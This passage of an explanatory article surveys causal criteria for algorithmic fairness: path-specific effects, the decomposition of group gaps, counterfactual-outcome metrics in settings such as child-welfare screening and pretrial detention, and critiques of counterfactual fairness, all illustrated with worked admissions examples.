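E stands for the average, and M(0) is the preparation an applicant would have had if A had been 0. The modeller sets a lower and an upper bound on the effect along the forbidden routes, then fits the model that best explains the data while keeping the effect within those bounds.

Nabi and Shpitser tried this on the Broward County records. They assumed that race could acceptably affect predictions of reoffending through prior convictions, but they forbade a direct effect. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black while keeping prior convictions the same multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

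The second experiment used Adult, a standard set of 48,842 census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000. Here they also forbade the effect of sex through marital status. The odds ratio along the forbidden routes was 3.16, and holding it near 1 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Predicting an income of $50,000 or less for everybody would have been more accurate, since that is correct for about three quarters of the people. Dropping sex from the inputs kept accuracy at 82% but left the effect through marital status in place.

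Part of the loss occurs because the method keeps unfair information out by averaging over the variables that the constraint covers, ignoring the information about them in the file. A bound on the average can also hide effects that cancel between people, as with the committee that admits only male engineers and female nurses.

### Correcting one person's file

Chiappa and Gillam applied the criterion to individuals. Under **path-specific counterfactual fairness**, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair routes only. Their method infers the person's background factors, then recalculates the file with A at its baseline on the unfair arrows. The table above uses this method.

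This keeps information that averaging discards. Suppose the college blocks the direct route and the route through the test alone. Averaging over test scores would give the applicant 8, the typical corrected result for someone with that preparation. Chiappa and Gillam's method would give 9, because the applicant scored one point higher on the test than expected for their preparation and group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests satisfying the criterion another way, by building the predictor only from variables known to be fair and from fair background factors extracted from the other variables.

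If only the direct route is unfair, the criterion reduces to the swap test. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) gives the example of a woman rejected by a college, where the effect of sex through department choice counts as fair. The test keeps her qualifications and department the same and changes her sex only on the arrow that leads directly to the decision. Nabi and Shpitser find the same idea in a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

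Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a definition that covers both levels:

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W]

D is now the yes-or-no decision, Π is the set of forbidden routes, and D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision a person would have received if A had been a′ along those routes and had kept its actual value elsewhere. W is the information that defines which people to average over. If W is empty, the condition concerns the whole population. If W contains everything the college observes and Π contains every route, the condition is counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that constraints of this kind can force a college to admit by lottery.

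### Splitting an observed gap

An auditor usually starts with a gap between groups and wants to know its causes. Part of the gap may be a **spurious effect**, which is not caused by the protected attribute. Suppose the second group's applicants are older on average, for reasons unrelated to any effect of group membership, and that their extra age adds 2 points to their scores. The college would then observe a gap of −6, made up of −1 from the direct route, −7 from the two indirect routes and +2 from the spurious effect of age. *Fair Enough?* (2023) places spurious effects causally before the protected attribute, and direct and indirect effects after it.

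In 2018, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derived a formula that divides any observed gap in this way. Write W now for the mediators, the variables through which A acts indirectly. Y₁ is the outcome a person would have with A = 1, and Y₁(W₀) is the outcome with A = 1 but the mediators as they would be with A = 0. One version of the split runs:

Direct: E[Y₁(W₀) | A = 0] − E[Y₀ | A = 0]

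Indirect: E[Y₁ | A = 0] − E[Y₁(W₀) | A = 0]

Spurious: E[Y₁ | A = 1] − E[Y₁ | A = 0]

In the first line, A changes for the members of group 0, but only as an input to the decision. In the second, their mediators change too. The third compares these people, now treated as group 1 in every respect, with the actual members of group 1. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three lines add up to the observed gap. Changing the mediators first can give different direct and indirect parts, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over the two orders.

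They applied this to 2018 census data on US government employees, where men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 (±$1,049) and an indirect effect of $5,126 (±$778) through marital and family status, education and work. They reported a spurious effect of −$1,675 (±$955) from age, race and nationality. The three figures add up to $13,431, but their formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781, so the sign of that effect is in doubt.

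The estimates rest on Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model. An analyst sorts the variables into the protected attribute, its mediators, other background variables and the outcome, but need not know how the variables within each set affect one another. The model assumes that no hidden cause influences both the mediators and the outcome. It counts an effect as direct if the effect does not pass through any recorded mediator, so if the records leave out career breaks, an effect of sex on pay through career breaks counts as direct. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore go further than the estimates justify when they read the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment.

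The assumption about hidden causes can change the answer completely. Suppose motivation, U₁, improves the college's test scores as well as preparation:

T = 5 + 0.5M − 5A + 0.5U₁ + U₂

Since U₁ = M − 10 + 4A, T is still M − 3A + U₂, and every possible record is as likely as before. But the route through the test alone now subtracts 5 points instead of 3, and the route through preparation subtracts 2 instead of 4. A college that wanted to accept only the preparation route would have to add 6 points to the second group's scores rather than 4, and it could not learn this from admissions data, however much it had. Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden cause, limiting a broader set of routes whose effect the data do determine, or working with upper and lower bounds. They reject the shortcut of deleting arrows from the graph until the calculation becomes possible, which they call "redefining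 success".

Real data raise the same difficulty. On the Adult records, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap between the sexes to the direct effect. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied different causal discovery procedures to the same records and found that a route could be visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. The estimated size of the direct effect therefore reflects the assumed graph as much as the labour market.

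Even so, separating the effects can reveal disparities that the total hides. In one set of loan records, *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) found no overall gap between the groups but a direct effect of about 3 points, partly offset by a spurious effect of about 1.7 points in the other direction. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, for linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate predictor satisfying demographic parity will almost never have direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. They also tested three standard methods for achieving parity on the COMPAS data. All three shrank the overall gap, but none removed all of the separate effects.

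### Who decides that a route is legitimate

None of this mathematics says which routes to forbid. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. That is convenient for the institution, which can reduce its measured discrimination by declaring one more route acceptable. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) splits a racial gap of 7.94 percentage points in New York mortgage denials in 2022 into 1.86 points of direct effect and 6.09 points through financial variables such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A lender whose regulator accepts those variables has a gap of less than 2 points to explain. (The figures themselves need caution, because they include a route through credit scores, which the public mortgage data omit.)

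Courts or regulators, rather than modellers, could decide which causal routes are acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over COMPAS in which a judge allows the use of age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. Such a ruling distinguishes between variables that a division into direct and indirect effects would group together, and it gives the modeller a definite list of allowed variables.

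The most common reason for accepting a route is its relevance to the task. Nabi and Shpitser accept a strength test for construction workers, even though sex affects the results, but would not accept one for accountants. They also reject a route through the number of an applicant's children, on the grounds that childbearing should not harm women's careers. In educational testing, *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) treats the ability a test should measure as a resolving variable. A question is then unfair if group membership affects the answers of people with the same ability. For the college, this amounts to accepting the route through preparation and rejecting the route through the test alone.

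Business necessity is the legal form of this argument. In the published edition of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) place the two legal doctrines at the ends of a spectrum. The minimum requirement, which they associate with disparate treatment, is that the protected attribute has no direct effect. The maximum, an extreme reading of disparate impact, is that it has no effect at all. Business necessity determines where a given case falls between the two.

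A third reason is responsibility for choices. Tang and colleagues describe a family of egalitarian theories that start from equal shares and allow departures that result from people's responsible choices. One branch, luck egalitarianism, also limits inequalities that come from brute luck. This reasoning supports accepting the effect of department choice at Berkeley if applicants chose freely. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a similar case, in which women do better than men of the same age on an accountancy test but leave the profession younger, so the two sexes get equal results overall. The same results may be acceptable if the women leave willingly, but could reasonably count as unfair if adverse circumstances drive them out.

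Responsibility is a weaker reason to accept a route than it first seems, because the part of the mediator at issue is caused by group membership, which nobody chooses. Preparation may reflect years of effort, but effort unrelated to group belongs to U₁, which blocking the preparation route doesn't change. The 4 points are what remains after setting U₁ aside. To hold the applicant responsible for them, the college would have to argue that people are responsible for choices their group's circumstances shaped. That is more plausible for a preference for literature over engineering than for the school a child attended.

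### When a legitimate mediator carries past injustice

The main objection to path-specific criteria is that a decision can satisfy them and still pass on the effects of past injustice. If segregation gave the second group worse schools, a college that accepts preparation as legitimate does this. The same objection applies to department choice, since girls may have learned early on that certain subjects were not for them.

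The usual reply separates the fairness of a decision-maker from the fairness of a society. Plečko and Bareinboim write that in the Berkeley case, society may be "guilty" of creating the wrong incentives, while the university itself may not be discriminatory. Tang and colleagues would call this a local view of justice because it covers only the relationship between a school and its applicants, whereas a global view includes the long-term effects on everybody else. Blocking the preparation route raises the applicant's score from 5 to 9, but the applicant still arrives with a preparation of 8 rather than 12. In the admissions model of Nilforoshan and colleagues, graduation depends on actual preparation, so a college that only corrects the score may admit students who then don't graduate.

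The reply works well for a college that had no part in the injustice, but much less well for a state that runs both the schools and the university, or for a bank whose own redlining kept families from building wealth. It is also uncomfortable when every institution uses it, because the school blames the neighbourhood, the college blames the school, the employer blames the college, and the full 4 points remain.

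Accepting a route as a fair basis for ranking people does not rule out compensating them. Nabi and Shpitser propose to represent affirmative action by requiring a minimum effect along chosen routes, whereas their usual constraint sets a maximum. The college could block the route through the test alone, leave the preparation route open, and replace its 1-point deduction with a 4-point bonus for the second group. The applicant's score would then be 13, the same as with all three routes blocked. American colleges could not do this for race, because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. Where the bonus is lawful, its advantage is honesty, because the college reports preparation as it is and has to defend the 4 points openly as compensation.

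## Counterfactuals about the decision: what would have happened under the other choice

Counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions depend on what would happen if a person's group were different. A second family of criteria keeps the group fixed and depends on what would happen under the other decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues divide causal definitions of fairness into these two families. The second family suits decisions meant to change what happens to people, such as giving a pupil a tutor, investigating a report of child neglect or detaining a defendant before trial.

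### Records that already reflect past decisions

An agency offers help to people at risk. In each of two groups of 200, 100 people would come to harm without help. The help always works, but the agency has given it to more people in group 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would come to harm without help | 100 | 100 |
| Received help and escaped harm | 80 | 40 |
| Came to harm, according to the records | 20 | 60 |

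A model trained on these records estimates the risk at 10% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The two groups have equal need, and group 1 looks safer only because the agency has helped it more. If the agency follows the model, it will move help away from group 1, whose lower risk depends on that help.

Ordinary fairness metrics are also misleading here. Suppose a tool flags exactly the 100 people in each group who need help. Measured against the records, its false positive rate is 80 of 180 in group 1 (44%) and 40 of 140 in group 2 (29%), so it violates equalized odds. Yet all of these "false positives" are people who escaped harm because they were helped. Another tool predicts the records perfectly, flagging 20 people in group 1 and 60 in group 2. It satisfies equalized odds but misses 80 people in need in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

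The problem also arises with less extreme numbers. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulated a school district where 40% of minority pupils and 20% of majority pupils would fail without a tutor. The district had been tutoring 60% of the minority pupils who needed it and 40% of the majority pupils who did. Their hypothetical tool had the same error rates in both groups when measured against recorded results. If tutoring always works, their figures imply that the tool flags 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 52% of the majority pupils who do. A district that tutored only the flagged pupils would therefore reduce help for the minority and increase it for the majority.

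### Three criteria

A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. Here D = 1 means intervening, D = 0 means leaving the person alone, and Y = 1 now means a bad outcome. Y(0) is the person's outcome without the intervention, and Y(1) is the outcome with it.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, rewrote the standard metrics by replacing the recorded outcome with Y(0). **Counterfactual equalized odds** requires:

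P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The tool must flag the same share of every group among people who would come to harm if left alone, and likewise among people who would be fine. The tool that flags everyone in need meets this criterion, but the tool that predicts the records does not, because it flags 20% of those in need in group 1 and 60% in group 2.

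**Counterfactual predictive parity** turns the condition round:

P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among people who receive the same prediction, the same share of each group would come to harm without help. The tool that predicts recorded outcomes fails this criterion too. Among the people it does not flag, 44% in group 1 need help, compared with 29% in group 2. Mishler and colleagues point out that predictive parity and equal error rates still conflict when the outcome is counterfactual, except under unrealistic conditions.

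The relevant potential outcome depends on the decision. For college admissions, it is Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore define predictive parity as requiring that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in every group.

**Principal fairness** uses both potential outcomes. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define it as:

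P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A) = P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1))

People whom the decision would affect in the same way must have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. In their example a judge decides whom to detain before trial, and the outcome is a new crime. Defendants fall into four types, known as principal strata:

| Type | Offends if released | Offends if detained | Detained, first group | Detained, second group |
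|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |

In both groups, the judge detains 80% of dangerous defendants, 50% of preventable and backlash defendants, and 20% of safe ones, so principal fairness holds. Counterfactual equalized odds fails because the judge detains 190 of the 290 defendants who would offend if released in the first group (66%), but 160 of 260 in the second (62%). The rates differ because dangerous defendants make up a larger share of those who would offend if released in the first group.

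The two criteria coincide if nobody can offend while detained, since Y(1), the outcome under detention, is then the same for everyone. Imai and Jiang report that new crimes occurred in detention in their data. Principal fairness also does not require the decisions to make sense. This judge detains dangerous defendants, who would offend even if detained, more often than preventable ones, who would offend only if released.

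### The child-welfare hotline

Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to test how much the choice of outcome matters. Call workers decide whether to screen a call in, which opens an investigation. Each record had over 1,000 features, and the outcome was another referral within six months. The researchers trained one model on all the calls, as is usual. They trained a second, counterfactual model only on calls that workers had screened out, to estimate the risk without an investigation.

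The usual model looked better when compared with the recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better when compared with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation. By those estimates, the usual model underestimated the risk for both black and white families. The counterfactual model was well calibrated for both groups against the estimates, but it seemed badly calibrated by race against the records, because workers investigated black families' calls more often and investigations reduced later referrals.

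Because those estimates rest on assumptions, Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' decisions about whether to remove a child from home after an investigation. At the existing screening rate, with about half of all calls screened in, the counterfactual model would have screened in 73% of the cases that ended in removal, and the usual model just over half. The counterfactual model scored 0.62 at predicting removal and the usual model 0.48, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

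This is good evidence that the usual training method misses families in need, though 0.62 is a weak score and the check depends on social workers judging risk competently. A new referral is also only a report, so if neighbours or teachers report some families more readily than others, a model of Y(0) will reproduce that bias.

The hotline data could not be used to test the effect of adjusting a tool to meet an ordinary fairness metric, because error rates were already similar by race. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people instead. Both groups had the same need and treatment removed 90% of the risk, but 71% of one group received it and 40% of the other. The original scores had a counterfactual false negative rate of 50% in both groups, using a version of the measure that averages scores. Equalising the ordinary error rates raised this rate in both groups, but more in the group that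 had received less treatment (64%) than in the other (58%).

### Estimating what did not happen

Nobody can observe how a family that received help would have fared without it. To estimate this, Coston and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome, that every kind of family had some chance of not receiving help, and that helping one family does not affect another family's outcome.

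Suppose that the 100 people in need in each group all have an earlier report on file, that nobody else does, and that only the agency's workload determined which of them got help. Everyone with a report who went without help came to harm (20 of 20 in group 1 and 60 of 60 in group 2), so the agency can infer that those it helped would have too. It has to compare people with similar files, because the harm rates among all unhelped people, with or without a report, are 17% and 38%, which still makes group 1 look safer.

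The inference fails if workers chose the people who sounded most desperate on the telephone and didn't record it, because the people they didn't help would then be the less desperate ones. It also fails if the agency helped everyone with a report, because there would be no unhelped people with a report to learn from. For the hotline, Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20% of calls that were almost certain to lead to an investigation. This exclusion matters little, because workers don't need a risk score for those calls.

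Both teams use "doubly robust" estimates. The method predicts each person's outcome without the intervention, then corrects the average using the prediction errors among people who didn't receive it, giving more weight to those who resemble the people who did. The estimate is sound if either the model of outcomes or the model of who receives the intervention is right, but an unmeasured factor that affects both can still bias the estimate.

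Hidden causes are a serious worry when the data include few facts about each defendant. Mishler and colleagues applied their method to 5,278 of the Broward County defendants, using only sex, age, prior crimes and the degree of the charge to account for who stayed in jail. They estimated that COMPAS rated as high-risk 43% of the black defendants and 24% of the white defendants who would not reoffend if released. Randomly changing 9% of the ratings brought these rates to 39% for black defendants and 42% for white defendants, while the overall error rose from 36% to 39%. They present this as an illustration of the method, which is appropriate because a judge learns far more about a defendant than those four facts.

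Principal fairness requires a further assumption because it concers both outcomes for the same person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that these pairs of outcomes cannot be identified without an assumption such as monotonicity, which holds that the intervention never makes things worse. In the judge example, monotonicity rules out the backlash type, people who would offend only if detained. If 50% of a group would offend if everyone were released and 20% if everyone were detained, then 20% are dangerous, 30% are preventable and 50% are safe.

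Assigning help by lottery would remove the worry about hidden causes and ensure that people of every kind appeared under each decision. It would still show only one outcome per person, so principal fairness would still need monotonicity. Courts are unlikely to detain people by lottery, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) instead randomised whether a judge received a risk score. The study compares the largest gap between groups within each type with and without the score, to see whether the score makes the judge's decisions fairer. The judge still chooses whom to detain, so the trial alone doesn't show how detained people would have behaved if released.

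Some courts also assign bail cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges then release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those defendants is evidence about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this near-random assignment to measure discrimination in bail decisions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) reduces the problem for New York's judges to one unknown for each race, the rate of misconduct if judges released everyone.

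### Are these criteria about process?

The formulas contain only decisions, potential outcomes and groups, so like the ordinary group metrics, they do not take an agency's reasoning into account. Imai and Jiang call principal fairness "fundamentally a group-level notion" and give an example that shows how much it differs from a rule about inputs.

In their example, a characteristic X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 overall and has no bearing on how detention would affect anyone, but the second group is more common at high values. A judge detains members of the first group when X is at least 0.4 and members of the second when it is at least 0.8. The judge therefore detains 36% of every type in both groups, so principal fairness holds, even though group membership determines whether anyone with X between 0.4 and 0.8 is detained. If the judge used 0.4 for everyone, the rates would be 36% for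 the first group and 84% for the second, and principal fairness would fail. Counterfactual fairness fails under the first rule and holds under the second.

These criteria are therefore best seen as group outcome metrics with a better outcome variable. Their one procedural feature is that they compare people by something the decision could not have altered. Imai and Jiang liken this to individual fairness, with similarity measured by potential outcomes. But a tool that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds does not guarantee fair decisions, because call workers and judges can ignore the score or add their own information.

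Coston and colleagues prefer this family partly because the other one could deny a tutor to a girl who needs one. If she is likely to fail because her parents and teachers supported her less than they would have supported a boy, she might not have needed a tutor had she been a boy all along, but she needs one now. The argument is persuasive for decisions that help people, but for burdens such as detention, the same reasoning favors the other family. If discrimination has raised a defendant's risk of reoffending, counterfactual equalized odds lets the judge act on that risk, and counterfactual fairness does not.

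### Equal treatment and equal results

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, treat action fairness and outcome fairness as separate requirements. **Action fairness** means that people with the same file have the same chance of receiving the intervention, whatever their group. **Outcome fairness** means that they can expect equally good results, whatever their group. A training programme might admit men and women at the same rate and still fail outcome fairness if childcare kept more women from finishing.

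Write f(s, a) for the expected result, where higher is better, for a member of group s under decision a, among people with the same file. Bian and colleagues prove that both kinds of fairness can hold together only if, for every such file:

[f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] × [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] ≤ 0

Neither group may be ahead under both decisions. Suppose that without training 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would find work, and that with training 50% and 70% would. Group 1 is behind without training and ahead with it, so a balance exists. If the programme admits a proportion π of each group, the results are equal when:

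π = [f(0, 0) − f(1, 0)] / ([f(0, 0) − f(1, 0)] + [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]) = 10 / (10 + 20) = 1/3

Both groups then find work at a rate of 43.3%. No other admission rate achieves this, though admitting everyone would leave both groups better off.

Suppose only 45% of group 1 would find work after training. Group 1 would then do worse than group 0 with or without training, so no common admission rate could equalise the results. The programme could get 45% of each group into work by admitting all of group 1 and half of group 0, but that would treat the groups differently. Lasting disadvantage usually follows this pattern, so the organisations most concerned about unequal results will often have to choose between equal treatment and equal results.

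When a policy cannot be fair in both its actions and its outcomes, Bian and colleagues look for policies that no other policy beats on both kinds of fairness, then choose the one with the best overall result. They tested this on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, measuring unfairness as an average squared gap between the sexes. A policy that was fair only in its actions had no measured action unfairness but an outcome unfairness of 0.40. Their policy had an action unfairness of 0.03 and an outcome unfairness of 0.18. The size of the outcome gap is partly artificial, because the data lacked premiums and the researchers generated them with a formula that included sex.

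For 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, the policy constrained only in its actions was fairer than the researchers' policy on both measures, scoring 0.00 and 0.02 against 0.09 and 0.06. By the researchers' definition, this should have ruled out their policy, which presumably survived because the method tolerates some estimation error. Their policy had a higher expected rate of work in start-ups, 22% against 15%, so in this case it was less fair in both ways but produced better results overall.

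## Disputes over what counterfactual fairness means and whether it can be checked

Counterfactual fairness depends on how an applicant would have fared if born into a different group. Nobody chooses that group, whereas the potential outcomes of a decision follow from options someone has, such as an agency's choice to help a family or leave it alone. Some critics deny that the question of how the applicant would have fared has a clear meaning. Others accept the question but doubt that anyone can check the answer. Two computer scientists have argued that the criterion amounts to little more than demographic parity.

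### Can race or sex be a cause?

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland raised an early version of the first doubt with their slogan "no causation without manipulation", which restricts causal claims to things that an experimenter could change. Pearl and others replied that being unable to manipulate something is no reason to deny that it has effects. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise an objection that would hold even if experimenters could change anything.

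Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to **modularity**, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed while the others stay the same. In the usual graph of the Berkeley case, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. Modularity implies that if society stopped steering women away from mathematics, "sex" would keep its meaning and its direct effect on an admissions committee. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree. They think that being a woman, as a social status, partly consists in facing such treatment, so some of the arrows leaving "sex" describe what it is rather than what it causes. They call this a constitutive relation. Similarly, hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule rather than a cause of it, and removing one leaves something that is no longer water.

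Their main analogy is religion. Suppose a graph has one arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and another to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that every Catholic could start going to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. A single Catholic who never goes to Mass does not change what Catholicism is.

A second example connects this argument to fairness. An admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society also steered people with such earlobes away from certain careers, rejecting them would be a different kind of act. A graph used to isolate "sex on its own" and measure its direct effect therefore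 leaves out the facts that make the effect objectionable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for dividing effects into direct and indirect ones. They want researchers to diagram what constitutes a category, and they accept that a moral theory would still be needed to determine which uses of the category are wrong. They do not explain how to score a classifier with such a diagram.

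Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, so a modeller cannot change a person's race while keeping that person's circumstances fixed. Only the view that race is a biological attribute seems to allow such a change, and that view is scientifically outdated.

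Even someone who rejects this argument has to choose a counterfactual. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated as high-risk, in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023). If Bob were White, he could have had White parents, or his parents could have had White parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or in a mostly White one. Anthis and Veitch leave open which of these counterfactuals to use.

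One reply is that an experimenter can change how other people perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart attribute this reply to Kusner and colleagues and reject it, arguing that there is no agreed perception of race. Their objection is weak because an employer who calls back fewer applicants with Black names is reacting to something, whatever the correct theory of race, and name-swap studies measure that reaction. But the reply supports only the swap test and does little for counterfactual fairness.

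Another reply treats the attribute as shorthand for many possible interventions and models its parts. At the university in the running case, membership of the second group lowers test scores by 8 points. Suppose 5 of these come from worse schools and 3 from questions that assume knowledge more common in the first group. An applicant from the second group scores 60, and the threshold is 65. The applicant would have scored 65 and been admitted with the first group's schools, 63 and been refused with only fairer questions, and 68 and been admitted with both changes. Each of these claims has a clear meaning, and so does "had the applicant belonged to the other group" once the modeller lists the changes it covers. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow similarly describe race as a "bundle of sticks" whose parts researchers can study separately. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic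 Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) describes as a "zombie" the argument that no aspect of race can be a cause because race is complex.

This second reply seems right for questions about one person. Sending one applicant to a better school does not change what it means to belong to the group, just as one lapsed Catholic does not change Catholicism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is stronger against claims about a whole society, such as claims about how committees would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics. The reply also has a drawback, because the verdict now depends on which changes the modeller includes, and the data cannot settle that choice.

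American courts already ask counterfactual questions. Anthis and Veitch cite the "but-for causation" test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), under which a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's sex had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that federal employment law also prohibits decisions in which sex was a "motivating factor" among others, so the counterfactual is at best part of the legal standard.

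### Two scores, only one of them observed

Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, shows why data cannot establish that a rule satisfies it, even if everyone agrees on what belonging to the other group would have meant for an applicant.

In a simple model, each applicant has two potential scores, X₀ in the first group and X₁ in the second, and both are normally distributed. The university observes only one of them, because each applicant belongs to one group. If group membership is as good as random, the university can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each potential score from its records, but not the correlation ρ between the two, because every value of ρ from −1 to 1 fits the data equally well. Randomly assigning people to groups would not help, because it would also produce only one score per person.

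Now let the university standardise each score within its group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds whatever ρ is. Take someone whose standardised score is z. In the other group, that person's prediction would follow a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires it to be exactly z, which is guaranteed only if ρ = 1. Suppose the university admits everyone with a standardised score of at least 0.5, and an applicant has a score of 1:

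| Correlation ρ | Average score in the other group | Chance of admission in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.0 | 31% |
| −1 | −1.0 | 0% |

The university's equation, T = 60 − 8A + U, implicitly sets ρ to 1, because it gives each person one background factor that counts equally in both groups. The altered model from the start, in which whatever helps one group hurts the other, sets ρ to −1. For an entrance test, ρ is surely closer to 1 than to −1. But nobody can show that it is 1 rather than 0.9, and at 0.9 almost one in five applicants with this score would have received a different decision.

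Silva accepts that some assumptions about counterfactuals can never be tested and favours partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data allow. With no limits on ρ, the range in this example runs from certain refusal to certain admission. Getting a useful range requires an argument about how people get their scores.

### Hidden common causes

The usual method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the recorded variables, such as paid tutoring that improves both college grades and law-school entrance exam scores. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, represent such a factor as a correlation between the error terms in the equations for those two variables. Modellers generally cannot determine the size of this correlation from the data. If it is not zero, the calculated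 error terms may not be independent of race, and a predictor that uses them may be unfair.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose a stress test for hidden causes. The modeller builds a predictor that would be fair if there were no hidden causes, sets a limit on how strong the correlations might be, and searches within that limit for the correlations that make the predictor most unfair. The modeller can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the weakest correlation that would produce it. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues report that even with strong hidden causes, counterfactually fair predictors deteriorated less than predictors that used every input or every input except the protected attribute.

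This is a sensible way to handle something nobody can measure, but it covers only one of the unknowns. The equations still add a single error term to each variable, which assumes that each person's error is the same in both worlds (ρ = 1).

### Who gets into the data

Dependence between the background factors and the protected attribute itself is more damaging. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the way people enter a dataset usually creates this dependence. The standard models imply **ignorability**, which means that if the men in the data had been women, their files as a group would look like those of the women in the data. Random assignment guarantees this in a medical trial. For law-school applicants, it would mean that every man who applied would still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied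 if he had been born a woman. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born women.

A variation on the university example shows how this misleads a modeller. Suppose the background factor U runs evenly from −3 to 21 in both groups and the second group's scores are 8 points lower, as before, but people apply only if they would score at least 57. Everyone in the first group applies, but only the two thirds of the second group with a U of at least 5 do. The applicants' average scores are 69 and 65, so someone who fits the university's equation to applicants alone will estimate the penalty at 4 points instead of 8. An applicant from the second group with 60 points would have scored 68 in the first group and been admitted. The fitted model puts that score at 64, which would also have been refused, so the refusal looks fair.

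Fawkes and colleagues make the same point with a disability that, on average, halves the time a student can work. Someone who has it and still qualifies to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. The standard model gives this person the counterfactual file of an average applicant without the disability. In the university example, the average applicant from the second group has 65 points and should have a counterfactual score of 73, but the model assigns 69, the first group's average.

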